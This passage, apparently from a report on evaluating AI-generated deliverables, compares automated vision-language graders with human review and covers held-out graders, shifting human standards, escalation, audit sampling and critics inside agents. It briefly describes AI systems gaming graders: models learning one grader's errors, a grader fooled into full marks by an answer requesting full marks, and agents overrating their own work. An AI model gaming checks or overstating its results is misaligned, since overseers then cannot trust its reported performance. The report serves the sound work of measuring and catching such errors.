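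In *AesCode*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined a held-out evaluation with human checks. They trained two Qwen models to write code for slides, posters and dashboards, using an image generator's picture of each design as a guide. During training, ordinary software checked details such as text and chart data, and a vision-language model answered yes-or-no questions about the design.

For the final evaluation, they used a different checklist, written from the request instead of the picture:

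1. They drafted the questions for 50 separate requests and removed ambiguous ones.
2. Annotators reviewed the questions and ranked pairs of outputs.
3. Gao and colleagues revised the procedure wherever the checklist and the annotators disagreed.
4. Once consistency exceeded 90%, they froze the procedure and applied it to 300 new requests, with about 36 questions each.

On this checklist, the smaller model's visual score rose by 31.1 percentage points and the larger model's by 22.4, compared with untrained models given the same pictures. Since the training never used these questions, the models can't have gained by learning their wording. Gao and colleagues also report strong agreement between the checklist and people's aesthetic judgments. The 90% figure is probably too high, because they revised the procedure until it passed that mark.

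The design still relies on vision-language models to answer both sets of questions from a rendering of the page, so a fault that such models tend to miss could remain after training and go unnoticed in the final check. The reported gains are in checklist scores, which don't show how many more pages a client would accept. To measure that, qualified people could judge pages from before and after training without knowing which are which.

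Li and colleagues used Qwen models as the critic and main grader, and added a second grader from another model family, InternVL, to guard against shared errors. A team can make the two graders' errors more independent by giving them different evidence, such as renderings for the training grader and measurements from the native file for the held-out grader.

A team also has to avoid using the held-out grader to choose between versions of a model. If it trains 20 versions and releases the one with the highest held-out score, it is selecting partly for that grader's errors. The team should choose a version with the training grader or another set of tests, then run the held-out grader once on that version. A widening gap between the two graders' scores is then a sign that the model is learning to score well on one of them in particular.

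### When people's standards change

People's verdicts can also shift over time. Someone who has seen hundreds of generated logos may become stricter about a common style or get used to it. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, looked for such a shift in ratings of research ideas. Sixty-three researchers rated six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea. Typically about three weeks later, they rated another set of AI-generated ideas and the same human-written one.

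The human-written idea was a control, since any change in its rating could not come from the idea itself. Its average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10. The second set of AI ideas, which a system had selected to fit the first ratings, scored 0.29 points higher than the first set. After Zhang and colleagues subtracted each person's change on the control, the second set scored 0.16 points lower than the first.

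The data are too noisy to establish Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that tuning to one round of ratings gave only a temporary improvement. The control's change has a 95% interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so the average standard may not have moved. The interval for the corrected result, −0.77 to 0.45, includes both no gain and the original gain of 0.29. The study does show that individual ratings are unstable. One person's rating of an unchanged idea had to move by about 4.4 points before the researchers could confidently distinguish the change from noise.

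Research ideas are more abstract than floor plans or web pages, so verdicts on visual work may be steadier, but the same method is easy to apply. A team can mix old deliverables into each new round of human grading, without labeling them as old, and compare the new verdicts with the earlier ones. Borderline deliverables are the most useful, because people will reject a corrupted file under any standard. The team needs far more than one old deliverable. Even if people regrade 100 and change 10 verdicts, the 95% interval for the change in acceptance rate is about ±6 points.

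If the standard has changed, a team that sends work to clients should use current verdicts, while one that wants to measure progress should have the same people judge old and new work together. Showing a fixed professional deliverable beside each item, as the Remote Labor Index does, may also help keep the standard steady.

### When to grade by hand again

| What happened | What people should grade |
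|---|---|
| A new model, or a new way of running an old one, produces the work | A sample of the new work that the grader accepts and a sample that it rejects |
| The grader's model, instructions, rubric or rendering software changes | Nothing at first. Rerun the grader on the existing calibration set and compare it with the verdicts already collected |
| The system starts to train on the grader's scores or revise its work to satisfy them | Work from before and after the change, in random order |
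| The grader's acceptance rate moves outside the range in the calibration set | The work it has newly started to accept or reject |
| The training grader and the held-out grader move apart | Items on which the two disagree |
| People's verdicts on repeated controls shift | The calibration set, if it will still serve as the reference |

An acceptance rate far outside the range in the calibration set is a warning sign that takes no extra work to obtain. In the Remote Labor Index calibration set, people had accepted between 2.5% and 4.2% of each model's work. The grader then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work. Whether or not that figure was right, the calibration set contained no model with an acceptance rate close to it.

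A first check needs only a random sample of 15 deliverables from the new model that the grader accepted. If people used to accept 75% of the work the grader accepted, they should accept about 11 of the 15. Fewer than eight would raise the alarm, since that would happen by chance less than 2% of the time if the rate had not changed. At most 15 of the 43 GPT-5.5 deliverables that the grader accepted were good, so this check would have raised the alarm at least nine times in ten. It takes less than nine hours of work, with three evaluators each spending 11.4 minutes per item.

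The team should also check 15 rejected outputs, since a sample of accepted ones can't show that the grader has become too strict. In a sample of 15 Gemini pictures that GenEval rejected, about 11 would have been correct. Where good work is rare, 15 rejected outputs will usually include no good ones, so the team needs a larger sample to measure sensitivity.

If either check fails, the team should stop reporting corrected acceptance rates for the new model until people have graded a random sample of its work. It should not pool the new verdicts with the old ones to estimate error rates. For example, pooling GPT-5.5's 225 bad deliverables with the earlier models' 928 would give a false acceptance rate of at most about 7%, even if the grader wrongly accepted 19% of GPT-5.5's bad deliverables.

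## Dividing the grading between models and people

How much a team can rely on an automated grader depends on how the team will use the scores. A grader may be good enough to choose between two drafts but far too lenient to decide what a client receives.

### Matching the evidence to the decision

| Decision | Most harmful error | Evidence needed before the grader decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two versions of a system | A bias toward one version | Agreement with people on close pairs from similar systems, in both orders |
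| Track progress over time | Error rates that change with new models | Human verdicts on a sample of each new model's work |
| Train a model | False acceptances that the model can learn to produce | A low false acceptance rate on work from the current round of training, and a held-out grader |
| Send work to clients | Any false acceptance | Human verdicts on work by the current model that the grader accepted |
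| State how much paid work AI can do | Any error in the acceptance rate | None so far. People have to grade a random sample |

A grader needs the least accuracy when comparing versions, because it can rank systems correctly despite errors on single items. In *UniGenBench++*, Wang and colleagues found close agreement between automated and human rankings of image models.

Absolute scores are harder to trust. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026), three vision-language models scored answers about images from 1 to 5. They matched the human score only 32% to 34% of the time and often gave the worst answers about a 3. A range around the automated score had to be about three points wide, on a scale that spans only four, to contain the human score 90% of the time. Some of this width comes from noise in the human scores, because only one person scored each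 answer. On image captions scored by several people, one grader's ranges were 4.5 times narrower. Graders can also be too lenient. In *The Image Reconstruction Game* (2026), all three graders rated images as more similar than people did, so a pass mark based on their raw scores would be too easy to reach.

A grader that selects training examples can be strict, since wrongly rejecting a usable example only wastes it. *Fara-1.5* (2026), a project that trains computer-use agents, rejects runs that were inefficient or in which the agent should have consulted the user first. For tasks that change a database, it also compares the database before and after the run to catch changes nobody requested.

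Before a grader sends work to clients by itself, people should check a random sample of what it accepts. If they check 59 deliverables and find no bad ones, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% are bad. To be equally confident that fewer than 2% are bad, they need to check 149 and find no bad ones.

### Sending unclear cases to people

Escalation lets the grader decide the clear cases and leaves the rest to people:

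1. The grader gives each deliverable a verdict and a measure of doubt.
2. The team uses a calibration set to find how much doubt it can allow before the grader's verdicts stop matching people's often enough.
3. When a new deliverable exceeds that limit, the grader gathers more evidence, such as another view of the 3D model.
4. If the doubt remains, a person judges the deliverable without seeing the grader's verdict.
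5. People also judge a random sample of the cases that the grader decided alone.

*Trust or Escalate* (2024) presents a version for text that guarantees a chosen level of agreement with people, as long as new cases resemble the calibration set. Step 3 follows *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026), which argues that declining to answer is wasteful when more evidence is easy to get. The extra evidence changes the grader's scores, so the calibration cases have to go through step 3 too.

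Tests of escalation to people on generated designs or 3D models are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from computer-use runs and handwritten exams. In *VeriCUA*, Sun and colleagues let a grader leave runs undecided. The last column below assumes that people would judge all the undecided runs correctly.

| Tasks | Share the grader decided | Accuracy on those | Accuracy if undecided runs count as failures | Accuracy if people judge them |
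|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 82% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 96.0% |
| Desktop | 78% | 88.7% | 79.5% | 91.2% |
| Scientific software | 70% | 91.6% | 86.4% | 94.1% |

Escalating 18% to 30% of the runs would therefore add about 6 to 12 points. The accuracy figures use scripted checks as the reference, and those checks are sometimes wrong.

Kortemeyer (2026), in *What a difference two years make*, had GPT-6 Astra grade 252 handwritten thermodynamics exams and flag the parts that a person should review. This sent 37% of the grading judgments to people. For the remaining work, R² between the automated and human totals rose from 0.937 to 0.980, where 1 means that one total predicts the other perfectly. Some of this gain may be an artifact, because the flagged parts differ between students and both totals rise or fall with the amount of work left to count. The model kept 46% of the judgments on the problem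 that included drawing a diagram, compared with 64% to 72% on the other three, so automated grading may save people less time on visual work.

### What each signal misses

**Stated confidence** is easy to collect but often far too high. Choi and colleagues found that all eight models they tested on questions about images were overconfident, one of them by almost 60 percentage points. A grader's internal probabilities can be just as misleading. In Kumar and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave its chosen score a probability above 99% in 83% of cases, but it matched the human score in only 32%.

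A grader's confidence can still separate easier cases from harder ones if the team sets the threshold using human verdicts. In *CHiLLER* (2026), which grades short written answers, the grader gave the same mark as the teacher on 82% of the answers it kept and 35% of those it passed to a person. But an early version gave full marks, with maximum confidence, to an answer that was just a request for full marks.

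*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a cheap text grader that sent GPT-6 the 31% of comparisons it was least sure about. Together, the two were 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. The cheap grader's confidence was a weaker guide to whether it was right when the worse answer was more elaborately written. An attractive render that hides a malformed 3D model could mislead a grader in a similar way.

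Disagreement among graders can't reveal an error that they all make. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this on text with the same cheap grader, Jev. When Jev was confidently wrong, other models repeated its mistake 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Passing Jev's doubtful cases to another model beat the best single grader by at most 2.7 points, which is a good reason to send those cases to people instead.

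The graders' reasons may be more informative than their verdicts. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026), a study of text moderation, found that comparing both was a more reliable way to identify items that divided people than measuring how much the graders disagreed. By the same logic, a floor plan that two graders accept for unrelated reasons may deserve a second look. Models may still fail to identify images that divide people, since *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) found that models' uncertainty about images corresponds only weakly to people's.

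**Repeated runs** can reveal unstable verdicts, but not mistakes that every run makes. An earlier version of Kortemeyer's system turned each diagram into a text description, then graded that description ten times. If the description left out a curve, all ten runs missed it. Keeping only the 84% of exams with the most consistent scores raised R² only from 0.46 to 0.49. Giving the grader different evidence works better than repeating the run. When Sun and colleagues added a pass that looked at the screen, agreement and the share of runs decided both rose more than when they added another pass of the same kind.

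**File checks** don't depend on how well a model interprets images, so they can catch errors that several model graders make. In *OpenComputer* (2026), fixed checks of the final state matched people's verdicts on 113 of 120 computer tasks, while a model reading the record matched them on 95. But file checks test only what someone thought to check, and a deck can open, contain editable charts and still be ugly. *EvoCowork* (2026), a test of office work, gives each presentation separate file and visual scores, then combines them. A team could have people review the decks that do well on one score and badly on the other.

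### Spending 100 hours on 1,000 deliverables

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 deliverables, an expert needs an hour to judge each one, and the team has 100 expert hours. In this invented example, the grader sorts the work as follows:

| Grader's verdict | Deliverables | People would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Clear accept | 200 | 160 |
| Unsure, leans toward accepting | 50 | 25 |
| Unsure, leans toward rejecting | 50 | 25 |
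| Clear reject | 700 | 30 |

People would accept 240 deliverables, or 24%. If the grader decided everything, 120 of its verdicts would be wrong. The team could spend its hours in several ways:

| What experts review | Wrong verdicts corrected | What the team can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | About 12 | The acceptance rate, to within 8 points, and the grader's error rates roughly |
| 100 of the 250 accepted | About 26 | The share of accepted work that is good (74%), to within 7 points |
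| All 100 unsure cases | 50 | The acceptance rate among unsure cases only |
| 50 unsure, 20 clear accepts and 30 clear rejects | About 30 | The acceptance rate, to within about 6 points |

A random audit is the simplest way to find out how much of the agent's work people would accept, but it does little to improve the batch, since 108 wrong verdicts remain.

Having experts review only the work the grader accepted suits a team that needs finished deliverables, because it could send clients only the 74 or so that experts approve. But the team would never learn that the grader had rejected 55 good ones. Even if experts reviewed all 250 accepted deliverables, the team could conclude only that the true acceptance rate was between 18.5%, if all the rejected work was bad, and 93.5%, if all of it was good.

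*ANCHOR* (2026) did this kind of audit on computer-use runs selected for training. People confirmed 87 of 100 runs that the grader had accepted, with a 95% interval of 79% to 92%. This helps in judging the quality of the training data, but it doesn't show how many good runs the grader rejected.

Having experts review the cases the grader is unsure about corrects the most verdicts and raises the share of accepted work that is good from 74% to 84%. But it leaves all 70 of the grader's confident mistakes uncorrected, and other graders are likely to share those mistakes. It also makes the grader look worse than it is, because experts would overturn half of the verdicts they saw, although the grader was right on 88% of the full batch.

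The last plan makes fewer corrections so that people can also check the confident verdicts. The team draws each group's sample at random and weights the results by group size. The plan is weakest on the clear rejects, because a sample of 30 would include only about one good deliverable. If it included none, up to 9.5% of that group could still be good, enough to add almost seven percentage points to the overall acceptance rate. A team that mainly wants to estimate the acceptance rate should move hours from the unsure cases to the clear rejects.

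### Critics inside the working agent

The Center for AI Safety's Remote Labor Index agents tended to be too optimistic about their own work, so the Center gave them a critic that sends drafts back for changes before submission. The Center reports that the critic improved the results. OpenAI used a related method in its *GDPval* experiments, where GPT-5 made four drafts and a GPT-5 grader chose the best (Patwardhan and colleagues).

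A critic can be more lenient than a final grader. *OneDayAgent* (2026) sensibly instructs its critic to judge the files instead of the agent's summary, and also not to fail work because it sees only a file's name and size. The second instruction avoids pointless revisions when the critic can't display a format. A final grader with the same instructions could accept a 3D model it had never opened.

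A critic makes the final grade less reliable when the critic and the final grader miss the same faults. Suppose a set of drafts has 100 faults. Experts can detect all of them, but both models can detect only the same 60. If the critic removes 50 of those 60, the grader's count falls by 83%, from 60 to 10, while the experts' count falls by 50%, from 100 to 50. The drafts have improved, but the grader overstates the improvement and misses 40 of the 50 remaining faults.

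*Generation Navigator* (2026) comes close to this situation, because it uses one automated reviewer both to train an image agent and to evaluate it. The reviewer agreed with people on about 70% of the comparisons in which people picked a winner. In the rest, it preferred the image that people liked less, so training can raise the agent's score by teaching it to produce more such images.

### Whether grading is easier than doing the work

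The main argument for automated grading is volume. At an hour each, 100,000 deliverables would take one expert about 50 years of full-time work. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) argues that comparing image-editing methods across several conditions takes thousands of judgments, more than people can keep up with during development. Models are also much cheaper, even for short checks. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) estimates that paying three people to check a written explanation of an image for a minute each costs $0.60, while GPT-6 Astra costs $0.017. People also accepted 96% of the explanations that GPT-6 Astra accepted.

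This shows why teams need automated graders, but it doesn't show that the graders are accurate. The image-editing study collected no human verdicts, and its graders agreed with each other only moderately.

The Center for AI Safety argues that grading complex work takes the same skills as doing it, including operating professional software, so a grader shares the weaknesses of the agents it grades. The Center says this is why its own grader overstated the acceptance rates of newer models.

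Grading work is often easier than doing it when the right verdict is to reject. One serious fault is enough to justify rejection, and noticing that a video lasts 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes takes no skill in animation. Accepting work is harder because the grader has to be confident that no serious fault remains in any file. This may be why a grader can look competent while most work is bad and then fail as the work improves.

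Better computer use would close part of the gap. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader called Gandalf that works in the same software environment as the agent and opens its files in their native formats. The test set was 2,464 rubric checks of investment-banking work, on which two bankers had agreed 92% of the time. Six of the nine kinds of check depended on details, such as formulas and links between files, that are lost when a file is converted to text or images. With GPT-5.4 models, Gandalf detected failed checks with an F1 score (which combines precision and sensitivity) more than 0.12 higher than the other graders'. With Gemini 3 Flash, its score roughly matched that of the strongest alternative (0.864 to 0.852) at a fifth of the cost.

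Gandalf works through code and a command line, which suits spreadsheets and slides but is very different from playtesting a game or judging a 3D scene as a designer would.

Some of the gap between graders and people remains even when there is no software to operate. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), a grader that saw the generated images directly penalized unreadable text and misaligned layouts less than people did. Better vision can help with such faults. When Kortemeyer switched from text descriptions of the exam diagrams to a newer model that saw the original pages, R² with human scores on one diagram task rose from 0.08 to 0.80. The new system also had a more detailed rubric, so vision may not explain all of the gain.

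Specific rubrics also make grading easier. In *DeliverBench* (2026), experts and an automated grader agreed on 92.45% of the checks of whether a professional project package is acceptable. The published figures imply agreement on 49 of 53 checks, which gives a 95% interval of 82% to 97%. The checks came from only three projects, all by one system. Agreement on individual checks is also weaker evidence than agreement on whether a client would accept the whole package.

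A team can reduce human review one type of work at a time, before graders are reliable at everything. For each type, it can plant faults that appear only in the native files and test whether the grader finds them. Once the grader does, and people confirm the work it accepts, the team can stop reviewing every item of that type. Spreadsheets may pass this test well before 3D scenes do.
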